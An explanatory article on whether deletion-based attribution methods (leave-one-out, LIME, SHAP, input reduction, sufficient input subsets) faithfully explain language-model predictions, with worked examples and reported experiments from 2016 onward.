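# Are Deletion-Based Explanations of Language Models Faithful?

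## Highlighting words by deleting them, 2016–2017

A deletion-based explanation of a language model is a set of scores, one for each word of an input. A program computes them by removing or replacing words and recording how the model's output changes. Developers usually display the scores by highlighting the sentence, with the strongest colour on the highest-scoring words. Such scores are called attributions, and attributions computed by altering the input are called perturbation-based explanations.

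The best-known methods date from 2016 and 2017, when they were used to explain small models that sorted reviews or newsgroup posts into categories. Researchers have since applied them to large language models that write whole answers, as Sun (2026) describes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. Sun also considers it an open problem to confirm that any explanation accurately describes what a model did.

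Most of the early work concerns text classifiers, which take a piece of text and return a probability for each label on a fixed list, such as 0.93 for "positive" and 0.07 for "negative" on a film review. The label with the highest probability is the prediction, and its probability is the model's confidence. A separate program first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model then turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. Many methods score tokens, but we say "word" where the difference has no effect.

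Suppose a review reads "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", and the display colours "superb" strongly and "acting" not at all. Most people will infer, perhaps wrongly, that the classifier relied on "superb" and did not need "acting".

### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) set out the terms the field now uses. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. Many earlier authors had conflated the two, or had tested for one while claiming the other.

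Either property can occur without the other, and *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) gives an extreme example of each case. A printout of all the model's internal numbers would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. An explanation made by asking people which words they would rely on themselves would look entirely sensible but have no connection with the model.

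An odd-looking highlight is therefore ambiguous. If a sentiment classifier's highlights fall on "the" and "a" instead of "awesome", we can't tell from the highlights alone whether the explanation is wrong or the classifier really depends on those words because of some quirk in its training data.

### What the datasets ask

Three collections of examples come up again and again in this literature:

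- SST-2 asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. It is the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which has sentiment labels for 215,154 phrases from 11,855 sentences.
- SNLI gives two sentences and asks whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. "It rains today", for example, follows from "it rains heavily today".
- SQuAD gives a paragraph and a question, and the model has to mark the stretch of the paragraph that answers the question.

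### Leave-one-out

The simplest deletion method scores a word by the fall in confidence when that word alone is missing. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied the idea to neural networks for language. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, wrote it in a compact form. Let $x$ be the sentence, $y$ the label that the model predicts for it, $f(y \mid x)$ the confidence in that label, and $x_{-i}$ the sentence without its $i$-th word. The score of the $i$-th word is

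$$g(x_i \mid x) = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i}).$$

A positive score means that the model's confidence fell when the word was deleted, and a negative score means that it rose. Scoring every word in a sentence of $n$ words takes $n$ extra runs of the model.

The original version by Li and colleagues differs in two respects. It follows the correct label instead of the predicted one, and it measures a relative change in the loss, $S = -\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label. Averaged over the test sentences that contain the word $w$, and with the sign set so that a helpful word scores above zero, the importance is

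$$I(w) = \text{average of } \frac{S(\text{without } w) - S(\text{with } w)}{S(\text{with } w)}.$$

Ranking words by the plain difference in confidence can give the opposite order from ranking them by the relative loss in log-likelihood. In an invented example, deleting one word lowers confidence in the correct label from 0.99 to 0.90, and deleting another lowers it from 0.90 to 0.50. The second word ranks higher by plain difference (0.40 against 0.09), but the first ranks higher by relative loss (about 9.5 against 5.6).

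On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, most of the highest-scoring words were ones a person would also pick. The team compared three recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sentence word by word. In the most accurate network, which reads the sentence in both directions, "masterpiece" scored 104, meaning that deleting it increased the loss by an average of 104 times its original value. The same word scored 3.3 in the least accurate network.

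The negative scores are more instructive, because here the method found mistakes that nobody would have found by checking whether the highlights looked reasonable. "Lacks" scored −0.88 in a favourable sentence that begins "what it lacks in originality it makes up for", so deleting it removed 88% of the loss. "Bonehead" scored −0.82 in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". In both cases the word's usual tone had pulled the network away from the right answer.

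Li and colleagues also erased single numbers from the word embeddings. In GloVe, a standard set of embeddings that here had 50 numbers per word, one number dominated almost every task. When the team removed it and retrained the network, another became dominant. Removing both and retraining did not reduce accuracy. So a high score shows that a particular trained model depends on the erased part, but the task itself may not require it.

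Scoring words one at a time doesn't measure the effect of phrases, so the paper also looks for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the predicted label. Checking every combination is impossible for a long text, so the team trained a second model by reinforcement learning to choose the deletions. Its basic reward was one divided by the number of deleted words if the label changed, and zero otherwise. On TripAdvisor hotel reviews, the second model mostly selected phrases about the aspect in question, such as the rooms or the service.

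The selections were shorter and tidier for a memory network than for the other type of classifier, and the team took this as a sign that the memory network was the better model. That may well be right, since a very similar memory network was also more accurate on all four aspects of the reviews. But the tidiness is evidence of plausibility, whereas the evidence connecting the phrases to the classifier is that deleting them changes its label.

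### LIME: many random deletions and a straight-line fit

Deleting one word at a time can miss much of the words' influence when several of them support the same prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which removes many words at once. LIME was designed to work on any classifier, because it needs only inputs and outputs.

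1. List the distinct words and give each a switch, 1 for present and 0 for absent. Switching a word off removes every occurrence of it.
2. Pick at random how many words to keep, then pick at random which ones, and delete the rest. Repeat this thousands of times (15,000 in the paper's simulated experiments).
3. Run the classifier on each of the damaged texts and record its probability for the label under study.
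4. Give each damaged text $z$ a weight according to its closeness to the original text $x$. The weight is $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance (cosine distance for text) and $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls off.
5. Fit a linear formula that predicts the recorded probabilities from the switches. A statistical procedure called Lasso first chooses a small number $K$ of words, and least squares then sets their coefficients. The coefficients are the scores.

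With $z'$ for the row of switches and $g(z')$ for the prediction of the linear formula, the fit makes this sum as small as it can with $K$ words:

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2.$$

The word "local" in the name means that the weights apply only to texts that differ slightly from the one being explained. A linear formula may be adequate for those texts even if the classifier as a whole is far too complicated for one.

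Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME's explanations were faithful on classifiers whose workings they could inspect. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on product reviews and limited each to at most ten words per prediction, so they knew which words counted. LIME recovered more than 90% of them. A greedy procedure that removed words one by one did poorly on the decision trees, where changing a single word often did not change the prediction. This is decent evidence of faithfulness for small, transparent classifiers, but it does not automatically carry over to large neural networks, where no such list of the words that counted exists.

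The paper's best-known text example involves a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re". These highlights revealed a real fault in the classifier, although a reader judging by plausibility would have rejected them because the words have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On separately collected web pages about religion, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%. A second classifier, trained after people had removed many of the words that would not generalise, scored lower on the newsgroup test (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%).

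Crowd workers who saw explanations of both classifiers were good at picking the one that would do better in the real world. This is evidence that LIME is useful, but it is weaker evidence that LIME is faithful than it might seem. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would trust the predictions with highlighted content words and so make better decisions, even though none of the highlights would reflect how the model worked.

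LIME also introduces uncertainty. Its deletions are random, so a second run can give different scores, and someone has to choose $\sigma$, $K$ and the number of samples. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) studies such sources of uncertainty and warns against overlooking them. Ribeiro and colleagues noted that if the classifier's behaviour is far from linear even for texts close to the original, there may be no faithful linear formula to find. They suggested measuring how well the formula fits the damaged texts and showing that figure to the user.

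### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a rule for dividing a group's winnings among its members when some contribute more than others and some contribute only in combination. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), an explanation method based on this rule. For a text, SHAP divides the model's confidence among the words.

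Start with no words and add them one at a time in some order. Credit each word with the change in confidence at the moment it arrives. The credit depends on the order, so go through every possible order and take the average. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ words and $v(S)$ the model's confidence when only the words in $S$ are present. The Shapley value of word $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

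The bracketed term is the change from adding word $i$ to the words in $S$. The fraction is the share of all word orderings in which exactly the words in $S$ come before word $i$. Leave-one-out uses only the term where $S$ contains every other word.

The attraction of the rule is a uniqueness theorem. Lundberg and Lee consider methods that give each feature a score and add the scores up, and they require these properties:

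- Local accuracy: the scores, together with the output for an input with nothing in it, add up to the model's actual output.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets a score of zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score does not go down.

Only Shapley values meet all of them. LIME with its usual weights does not, so its scores can break local accuracy, consistency or both.

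The theorem doesn't specify how to compute $v(S)$, which depends on what it means for a word to be absent. Most models cannot take an input with missing features. SHAP averages the model's output over the values those features might have had, and programs often approximate this by treating features as independent, which words in a sentence are not. Other options are to delete the word or replace it with a neutral symbol, and the scores depend on the choice. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) give an example with a model that multiplies two numbers, both equal to 1. If "absent" means 0 for both, each gets half the credit. If it means 1 for the first and 0 for the second, the second gets all of it, even though the model and the prediction are the same.

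Exact Shapley values are also expensive. A text of 20 words has 1,048,576 subsets, and the count doubles with every further word. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at roughly 20 features. Programs therefore average over a random sample of orders, or use Kernel SHAP, which is LIME's regression with different weights and no Lasso. If $z'$ has $|z'|$ words switched on out of $n$, its weight is

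$$\pi(z') = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(n-|z'|)}.$$

For a ten-word text, versions with one word missing or only one word left each get a weight of 0.1, while a version with five words left gets about 0.0014. The full text and the empty one get infinite weight, so the fit must match the model exactly on both. LIME instead gives more weight to texts closer to the original. The regression returns the exact Shapley values when it uses the Shapley weights and includes all subsets.

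Lundberg and Lee also tested their mathematics against people's judgments. Thirty participants learned a rule for a sickness score: 5 if a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 with neither. They then divided a score of 2 between the two symptoms. Shapley's rule gives 1 to each. Leave-one-out would give −3 to each, because removing either symptom raises the score from 2 to 5. Across this task and a similar one about sharing money, people's answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT, a method that works backwards through a network. The participants knew the rule they were explaining, so their answers are evidence of more than popularity. Still, the test shows which division of credit people find natural, and −3 is more useful to someone who wants to know what would happen if the cough cleared up.

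### Gradients as a cheap approximation

A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number in a word's embedding. Each slope measures how fast the model's confidence would change if that number changed slightly. Multiplying each slope by its number and adding up the products estimates the effect of removing the word. One forward and one backward pass through the network give this estimate for every word at once, whereas leave-one-out needs a separate run for each word. In their experiments, Feng and colleagues found that this method selected the same words for removal as trying each deletion in full. However, it requires access to the inside of the model, and the slopes describe only very small changes, whereas deleting a word is a large one. If the confidence is already close to its maximum, the slope can be near zero even for a word that contributed a lot to it, a problem known as saturation.

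### Two phrases, several answers

An invented example shows how far the methods can diverge. Suppose a sentiment classifier's confidence in "positive" is 0.8 for "not bad", 0.1 for "bad" alone, 0.4 for "not" alone, and 0.5 for an empty text.

Leave-one-out gives "not" a score of 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 and "bad" a score of 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. Both words appear to support "positive", with "not" supporting it more strongly.

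The Shapley values average each word's contribution over the two possible orders. If "not" comes first, it changes the confidence from 0.5 to 0.4, a contribution of −0.1. If it comes second, it changes the confidence from 0.1 to 0.8, a contribution of 0.7. Its average is 0.3. "Bad" contributes −0.4 when it comes first (0.5 to 0.1) and +0.4 when it comes second (0.4 to 0.8), for an average of 0.0. The two scores add up to 0.3, the difference in confidence between the full phrase and the empty text, as local accuracy requires.

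So "bad" gets a Shapley value of zero, although deleting it would halve the confidence and change the prediction to "negative". The value is zero because two large effects cancel, and a highlighted sentence would show "bad" the same way as a word the classifier ignored.

The second phrase is "superb, brilliant". The confidence in "positive" is 0.96 with both words, 0.95 with either one alone, and 0.50 with neither. Leave-one-out gives each word a score of only 0.01, because the remaining word keeps the confidence at 0.95. Both words therefore look unimportant, even though deleting them together lowers the confidence to 0.50. The Shapley value of each word is 0.23, the average of the 0.45 it adds on its own and the 0.01 it adds when the other word is present.

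What LIME would report depends on its weights. Leave out the random sampling and the Lasso step, and suppose that the full phrase has a weight of 1, each single word 0.5 and the empty text 0.1. The linear fit then lands between the other two methods:

| Method | "not" | "bad" | "superb" | "brilliant" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Linear fit with the weights above | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
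| Shapley values | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

As the weight of the empty text approaches zero, the fit moves to the leave-one-out scores. With the same classifier but all four weights equal, the fit gives the Shapley values for a two-word phrase.

The entries in the table are all correctly computed from the same few outputs of the same classifier, but they differ because each method measures something different. Leave-one-out measures how the classifier's output for this phrase changes when one word is removed. A Shapley value is a word's average contribution over all the orders in which the phrase can be built, and the values for all the words add up to the total. The linear fit roughly predicts the classifier's output on similar texts, for some chosen definition of "similar". For someone who wants to know whether the prediction depends on "bad", the 0.40 is the relevant score and the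 0.00 is badly misleading. For "superb, brilliant", the leave-one-out score is the misleading one.

This makes it hard to test whether such scores are faithful. No method can beat leave-one-out on a test that deletes the top-scoring word and measures how far the confidence falls, because leave-one-out scores words by that same fall. Similarly, a test that requires the scores to add up favours Shapley values. A test can show that a method is wrong only once "important" has been defined, and much of the later disagreement over faithfulness arose because people meant different things by the word.

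A word's score can mean many things, depending on the method. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, 2020) fits 26 existing methods, including LIME and SHAP, into one scheme. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which behaviour of the model they explain, and how they turn the results into a score for each feature. These choices matter in practice. Sarpong and Commey compared six attribution methods on four tasks and report that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that a heatmap should be published with the assumptions behind it.

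All the deletion methods assume that the model's output on a damaged text is informative about the intact one. But a damaged text may be out-of-distribution, meaning that it is unlike the model's training data. If a classifier was trained on whole reviews, its training data may never have included "not" by itself, so its output of 0.4 for that word could be due as much to the strangeness of the input as to the absence of "bad". Since 2018, researchers have disagreed about how much this matters.

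## Input reduction and its nonsensical leftovers, 2018

The methods of 2016 and 2017 highlight the highest-scoring words. Feng and colleagues instead deleted the lowest-scoring words one after another. If a low score means that a word hardly matters, this should leave only the words the model needs, and those should roughly match the words that a heatmap highlights. In their experiments the inputs shrank, often to a single word, and the models still gave the same answers. But the remaining word was often something like "did", from which nobody could work out what the question had been.

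### The procedure

The team called this procedure input reduction. In its basic form it works as follows:

1. Score every word of the input by leave-one-out, or by the gradient estimate of it.
2. Delete the word with the lowest score.
3. Run the model on the shortened input. If the prediction is still the same, go back to step 1 and score the remaining words afresh.
4. If the prediction has changed, put the last word back and stop.

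The program preserves the model's own prediction without using the correct answer, so the model is exactly as accurate on the reduced inputs as on the originals. The informative results are how short the inputs get and how confident the model remains.

Leave-one-out is slow here because the program recomputes the scores after every deletion. Reducing a ten-word question to one word takes 10 + 9 + … + 2 = 54 runs of the model. The gradient estimate, which the team used throughout, takes only nine forward and backward passes.

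Always deleting the single lowest-scoring word may miss the shortest leftover, so the team added beam search, which follows several partly reduced versions at once. At each step the program may delete any of the $k$ lowest-scoring words. The team set $k$ to 5 because larger values gave similar results, and narrowed the search as the input shrank. With $L$ words left, the width is $\max(1, \min(5, L-3))$. The search therefore has its full width of five when eight or more words remain, and the program deletes only the lowest-scoring word when four or fewer remain.

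The main experiments used three tasks, each of which pairs a text with something else:

- On SQuAD, the model was the DrQA Document Reader, which picks a start and an end for the answer in the paragraph. The program deleted words from the question only, and the prediction counted as unchanged only if DrQA marked exactly the same stretch.
- On SNLI, the model was BiMPM (Bilateral Multi-Perspective Matching), and the program shortened only the second sentence.
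- VQA (Visual Question Answering) asks questions about photographs. The model was a network called Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer, and the program again shortened only the question.

All three networks read text with an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. The team reports similar results for two tasks where the input is a single text, sentiment analysis and the trivia game Quizbowl. They focused on paired inputs because these make it more obvious that one word of a question can't be enough.

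### What was left

In one SQuAD paragraph, John Jacob Astor IV invests $100,000 for Nikola Tesla to develop a lighting system, and Tesla uses the money for his Colorado Springs experiments. DrQA correctly answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78. When input reduction cut the question to "did", DrQA gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

An SNLI example pairs a scene of a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street with the sentence "Two man is dancing on the street". BiMPM labelled the pair a contradiction with a confidence of 0.977. Input reduction left only the word "dancing", which BiMPM also labelled a contradiction, with a confidence of 0.706, although the man and woman are dancing. On average, the reduced inputs were 2.27 words long on SQuAD, 1.50 on SNLI and 2.30 on VQA. Confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose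 on VQA.

In one example, the paragraph says that the Panthers used the San Jose State practice facility and that the Broncos practised at Stanford University. DrQA answered "Stanford University" at every step of the complete reduction path.

| Question | Confidence in start and end of answer | Next word deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90, 0.89 | Broncos |
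| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.88 | the |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91, 0.88 | for |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92, 0.89 | Bowl |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94, 0.90 | the |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93, 0.90 | Where |
| did practice Super? | 0.40, 0.50 | |

Deleting "Broncos", the first word removed, makes the question unanswerable because nothing else in it identifies the team. A careful reader would be unsure which of two practice grounds is the answer. But DrQA's confidence hardly changed, and the gradient estimate had ranked "Broncos" as the least important word in the question.

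The confidence drops sharply at the last step, but the procedure only requires the answer to stay the same. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) applies the same idea to the steps of a model's written reasoning. It distinguishes keeping the same answer from a stricter condition, which requires all the output probabilities to stay nearly the same. The last deletion would have failed the stricter condition.

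### What people made of the fragments

For each task, the team took 200 examples that the model had answered correctly. One group of crowd workers answered the originals and another answered the reduced versions. In a second test, workers saw an original with two shortened versions of equal length, one made by input reduction and one by deleting words at random, and chose the shortened version they preferred.

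| Task | Human accuracy, original | Human accuracy, reduced | Share preferring input reduction to random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40 | 27.66 | 42.31 |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.64 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20 | 60.60 | 49.87 |
| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 | 61.60 |

The SQuAD accuracies are F1 scores, which measure the word overlap between a given answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 100. The other figures are percentages.

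On SQuAD and on the entailment pairs, people lost most of their ability to answer. Their 27.66% accuracy on the entailment pairs is below the one third expected from guessing among three labels. Accuracy on the neutral pairs hardly changed, but people were not good at them to begin with. "Neutral" is also a natural choice for workers with too little information to decide, so they may often have been right without being able to tell.

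Feng and colleagues wrote that the reduced examples lack the information to support any label, but this is too strong for the contradiction pairs, which fit their account least well. People still got 60.60% of these pairs right after reduction, and examples in the paper's appendix suggest why. One pair describes a man in a black shirt playing a guitar and then claims that "the man is wearing a blue shirt". The claim is reduced to "blue", the word that makes it false. In another, a man is adjusting dials, and "a man is sleeping" is reduced to "sleeping". Both remaining words are good explanations of the contradiction.

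"Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult" also describes the workers' preferences between input reduction's fragments and random ones as almost fifty-fifty. That description fits SQuAD and two of the three SNLI labels, but workers leaned towards the reduced fragments on VQA and towards the random ones on SNLI's entailment pairs.

### Two diagnoses

Feng and colleagues put the results down to overconfidence and to an instability in the scores themselves.

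Research on image classifiers had already produced "rubbish examples", inputs such as random noise that a network classifies with high confidence even though a person would not assign them to any category. Input reduction turns a valid question into a rubbish example by removing one word at a time. Standard training does little to prevent this, because it pushes the model to put a high probability on the correct label of each real example and never includes fragments for which the model should have low confidence.

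One possible cause of the fragments is overfitting. Late in training, networks can keep reducing their loss by becoming more certain without becoming more accurate. If so, earlier copies of the model should behave better. The team ran input reduction on copies of DrQA saved after every pass through the training data and got similar results on the early ones, so stopping training sooner would not have helped. They also doubted that the usual fix for overconfidence would work, because it rescales all of a model's confidences by a common factor without correcting those for particular inputs such as fragments.

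Overconfidence explains why the confidence score stays high, but it less clearly explains why the answer stays the same. With "Broncos" deleted, the model could just as easily have been confident about San Jose State. Part of the reason must be that the program keeps only deletions that don't change the answer.

The second diagnosis is that heatmaps can change completely after a trivial deletion. One example is the SQuAD question "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" At the second step of the reduction, "advertisement" had the highest leave-one-out score of the remaining words. One deletion later it had the lowest, although the deleted word was supposedly the least important. The team called this second-order sensitivity, meaning that a deletion can barely affect the prediction but still change its explanation.

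A little algebra shows what such a shift means. Let $x_{-ij}$ be the sentence without words $i$ and $j$. Deleting word $j$ changes the score of word $i$ from $f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i})$ to $f(y \mid x_{-j}) - f(y \mid x_{-ij})$. If word $j$ looked unimportant, then $f(y \mid x)$ and $f(y \mid x_{-j})$ are almost equal, and they cancel:

$$\text{change in the score of } i \;\approx\; f(y \mid x_{-i}) - f(y \mid x_{-ij}).$$

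The right-hand side is the score word $j$ would have without word $i$. So the heatmap shifts whenever a word that seems unimportant in the full sentence matters once another word is removed.

This can happen in a sensible classifier. In the invented phrase "superb, brilliant" from the previous section, deleting "brilliant" lowers the confidence by only 0.01, but the score of "superb" then jumps from 0.01 to 0.45 because the classifier can no longer rely on "brilliant". The fall of "advertisement" is harder to defend, because by the same formula it means that with "advertisement" gone, deleting the other word would have raised DrQA's confidence.

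Either way, the shifts are a good argument against reading a heatmap as a list of separate contributions that add up to the prediction, but weaker evidence of a fault in the model. Redundancy also explains part of the mismatch between input reduction and leave-one-out. Input reduction would keep one of the two words of praise, whereas leave-one-out assigns almost no importance to either.

### Teaching the model to doubt fragments

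If the trouble is that models are never taught to be unsure about fragments, the obvious remedy is to teach them. The team ran input reduction on all the training examples and collected the leftovers in a set $\tilde{\mathcal{X}}$. Where beam search found several leftovers of the same minimum length, they kept them all. They then continued training each model so as to maximise

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log f(y \mid x) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\tilde{x} \in \tilde{\mathcal{X}}} \mathbb{H}\bigl(f(y \mid \tilde{x})\bigr).$$

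The first sum is the ordinary training objective on complete examples. In the second, $\mathbb{H}$ is the entropy of the model's output, which is highest when the model gives every label the same probability. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two sums (0.001 for SQuAD and SNLI, 0.0001 for VQA). Training alternated between two batches of complete examples and two batches of fragments.

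Accuracy on complete inputs stayed where it was: 77.41 before and 78.03 after on SQuAD, 85.71 and 85.72 on SNLI, 61.61 and 61.54 on VQA. The leftovers grew from 2.27 to 4.97 words on SQuAD, from 1.50 to 2.20 on SNLI and from 2.30 to 2.87 on VQA. The Tesla question now shrank to "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52. The team then repeated the human tests:

| Task | Human accuracy on reduced inputs after fine-tuning (change) | Preference over random deletion after fine-tuning (change) |
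|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 51.61 (+19.89) | 62.75 (+9.05) |
| SNLI, entailment | 32.37 (+4.71) | 50.62 (+8.31) |
| SNLI, neutral | 50.50 (−2.16) | 58.94 (+8.30) |
| SNLI, contradiction | 63.90 (+3.30) | 56.92 (+7.05) |
| VQA | 51.85 (+11.25) | 61.88 (+0.28) |

As a baseline, the team fine-tuned models on inputs shortened at random to the same lengths. This neither raised the models' accuracy nor lengthened the leftovers, so the benefit came from the particular fragments rather than from training on short inputs in general.

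Longer leftovers were nearly guaranteed, because a model trained to be unsure about "did" will change its answer sooner as words are removed, which ends the procedure earlier. Longer fragments are also easier for people to answer. The preference test is better evidence because it compared versions of the same length, and the fragments from input reduction gained about nine points on SQuAD.

However, the improvement was in plausibility. The fine-tuned model is a different model, and nobody checked whether it handles complete questions differently from the original. It may have learned to need more words before giving a confident answer, or it may use the same cues as before on complete questions and have learned only to lower its confidence on fragments.

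### Which is at fault, the model or the explanation?

Feng and colleagues mostly blamed the models. In the Broncos example, leave-one-out would not highlight "Broncos", and they considered this correct because DrQA's prediction did not depend on that word's presence. A user who noticed the missing highlight would have found a defect in the model. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the heatmap would be faithful but implausible.

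They criticised leave-one-out on a narrower point. Sometimes a model's behaviour becomes unreasonable only after several words have been deleted, and leave-one-out cannot reveal this because it never deletes more than one word from the full sentence. This limitation matters to anyone who wants to know how a model will cope with incomplete questions, but less to someone who only wants to know which single words a prediction depends on.

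Calling the fragments rubbish assumes that the model ought to be unsure about them. A second group of researchers, working at about the same time, took fragments of this kind to be the explanation itself. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, defined a sufficient input subset as a smallest possible set of words $S$ that is enough for the model's decision when everything else is hidden. If $x_S$ is the input with only those words visible and $\tau$ is a chosen confidence threshold, the condition is

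$$f(x_S) \geq \tau.$$

Like input reduction, their search removes the least important word at each step, but it replaces the word with the average word embedding instead of closing the gap. It also continues until it has hidden every word, then restores the most recently hidden words one by one until the confidence reaches the threshold. Confidence can dip below the threshold and recover later, so a search that stops at the first failure, as input reduction does, may miss a much smaller set.

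After finding one sufficient set, the program hides it and searches the rest of the text for another. It repeats this until the remaining text no longer supports the decision. One beer review contained three separate sets of words, each enough by itself for a network to predict a high rating for aroma.

These explanations were mostly readable. Typical sets for a network that rated aroma were "smell amazing wonderful" and "creme brulee". But Carter and colleagues judged an explanation by whether it preserved the network's decision, not by its readability. For some reviews, a person had marked the sentences about aroma, and the team checked what the network predicted from those sentences alone. Often they were not enough to preserve its decision, so in those cases the passages people considered relevant were poor explanations of what the network did.

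Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) extended the argument to photographs in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, and kept only the 5% of pixels that a backward search ranked highest. One network scored 92.5% on both the complete test pictures and the reduced ones. Four people averaged 19.2% on the reduced pictures. When the 5% of pixels were chosen at random, the network's accuracy was about chance.

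The team then trained new networks on only the selected pixels, and these also reached 92.5% accuracy on test pictures reduced in the same way. They concluded that the sparse patterns carry real information about the categories and are not just a by-product of overconfidence. The 2018 work on text had not examined this possibility. If a model relies only on such patterns, a faithful explanation has to look nonsensical, and a method designed to produce sensible highlights will mislead its users.

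A weakness of the retraining result is that the positions of the surviving pixels may reveal the category. The search selected those pixels to support the prediction of a network that had seen the whole picture. If it tended to keep the left edge of ships and the right edge of frogs, a new network could learn to predict the category from the positions alone.

### Enough for the answer, but used for it?

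A sufficient fragment proves that the model gives this answer when it sees only these words, but not that it relied on them when it saw the full text. The beer review had three sufficient sets, and the procedure doesn't show which of them, if any, the model relied on when it read the whole review. The search method can also affect the result. In the picture experiments, one network's selected pixels clustered along the bottom border only because of how the program broke ties between equally unimportant pixels, and a second search algorithm found different pixels that were also sufficient.

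The fragment may also contribute nothing. In *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020) let the program delete every word of a question. On SQuAD, the most common leftover, at 40%, was the empty string, meaning the model picked the same answer from the paragraph with no question. DrQA's "did" may likewise have happened to survive when the model needed only the paragraph. Carter and colleagues' 2018 method guards against this problem by returning no explanation if the model would make the same decision about an average, uninformative input.

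So a nonsensical fragment alone is not enough to show that the model uses it. It would help to know what the model predicts from an empty question, and whether other fragments of the same length do equally well. The case is fairly good for "Broncos", because a single deletion from an otherwise intact question left the answer and the confidence unchanged, but much weaker for "did", because a one-word question is far out-of-distribution.

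### Later models

Longpre and colleagues also reran input reduction on BERT and XLNet, networks trained on large amounts of general text before they are trained on a particular task. The leftovers were not meaningfully longer than before. SQuAD questions averaged 11.5 tokens, and their leftovers averaged 2.3 for BERT and 2.7 for XLNet. BERT's confidence was higher on the leftover than on the full question in 85% of cases. People scored an F1 of 91.2 on the original questions, 41.6 on BERT's leftovers, 37.6 on XLNet's and 26.5 on randomly shortened questions, so the leftovers were hard for people to answer but somewhat easier than random ones.

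The team used these results to dispute that overconfidence was the cause. Other researchers had found that pre-trained networks have more realistic confidence levels, even on unfamiliar material, so if overconfidence were the cause, the leftovers should have become longer and more sensible. But those findings came from complete texts. A network that is more confident about a two-word fragment than about the question it came from is still overconfident about fragments, even if its confidence in complete texts is realistic. The rerun does show that better confidence estimates in general do not fix the problem.

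Their other argument comes from repeating a simplified version of the entropy fine-tuning with six different training sets. The leftovers again became longer, and people's F1 on the SQuAD leftovers rose to 60.7. But the model's average F1 fell by 2.7 points across twelve test sets, most of them from sources it had not trained on. Perhaps the fragments carry a useful signal that people can't read, and the fine-tuning suppresses it. The evidence for this is modest, since the effect varied a lot between datasets and the SQuAD model gained 3.1 points on a set of deliberately misleading paragraphs. Flaws in the datasets are a competing explanation.

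Input reduction sometimes left words that made sense. *Adapt or Get Left Behind* (Rietzler, Stabinger et al., 2019) used it to find out why BERT misjudged certain restaurant and laptop reviews. In "The staff should be a bit more friendly", it left "friendly" for standard BERT, which predicted a positive opinion, and "should" for a version with extra training on restaurant reviews, which correctly predicted a negative one. The program never deleted the thing under review (here "staff"), so some context remained. The paper discusses only a selection of examples and reports that most of the leftovers made sense, so it shows that the method can be useful, but not how often.

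No one appears to have published a rerun of the 2018 experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. The nearest work shortens prompts for models that write text. *Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024) took Wikipedia passages averaging 39 tokens and deleted tokens as long as Pythia-6.9B still wrote exactly the same continuation. On average, 61% of the tokens could be deleted. The remaining text often read like a telegram, and the last token was almost always kept. Keeping a whole continuation identical is much harder than keeping one label, which probably explains why about 15 tokens were left instead of one or two.

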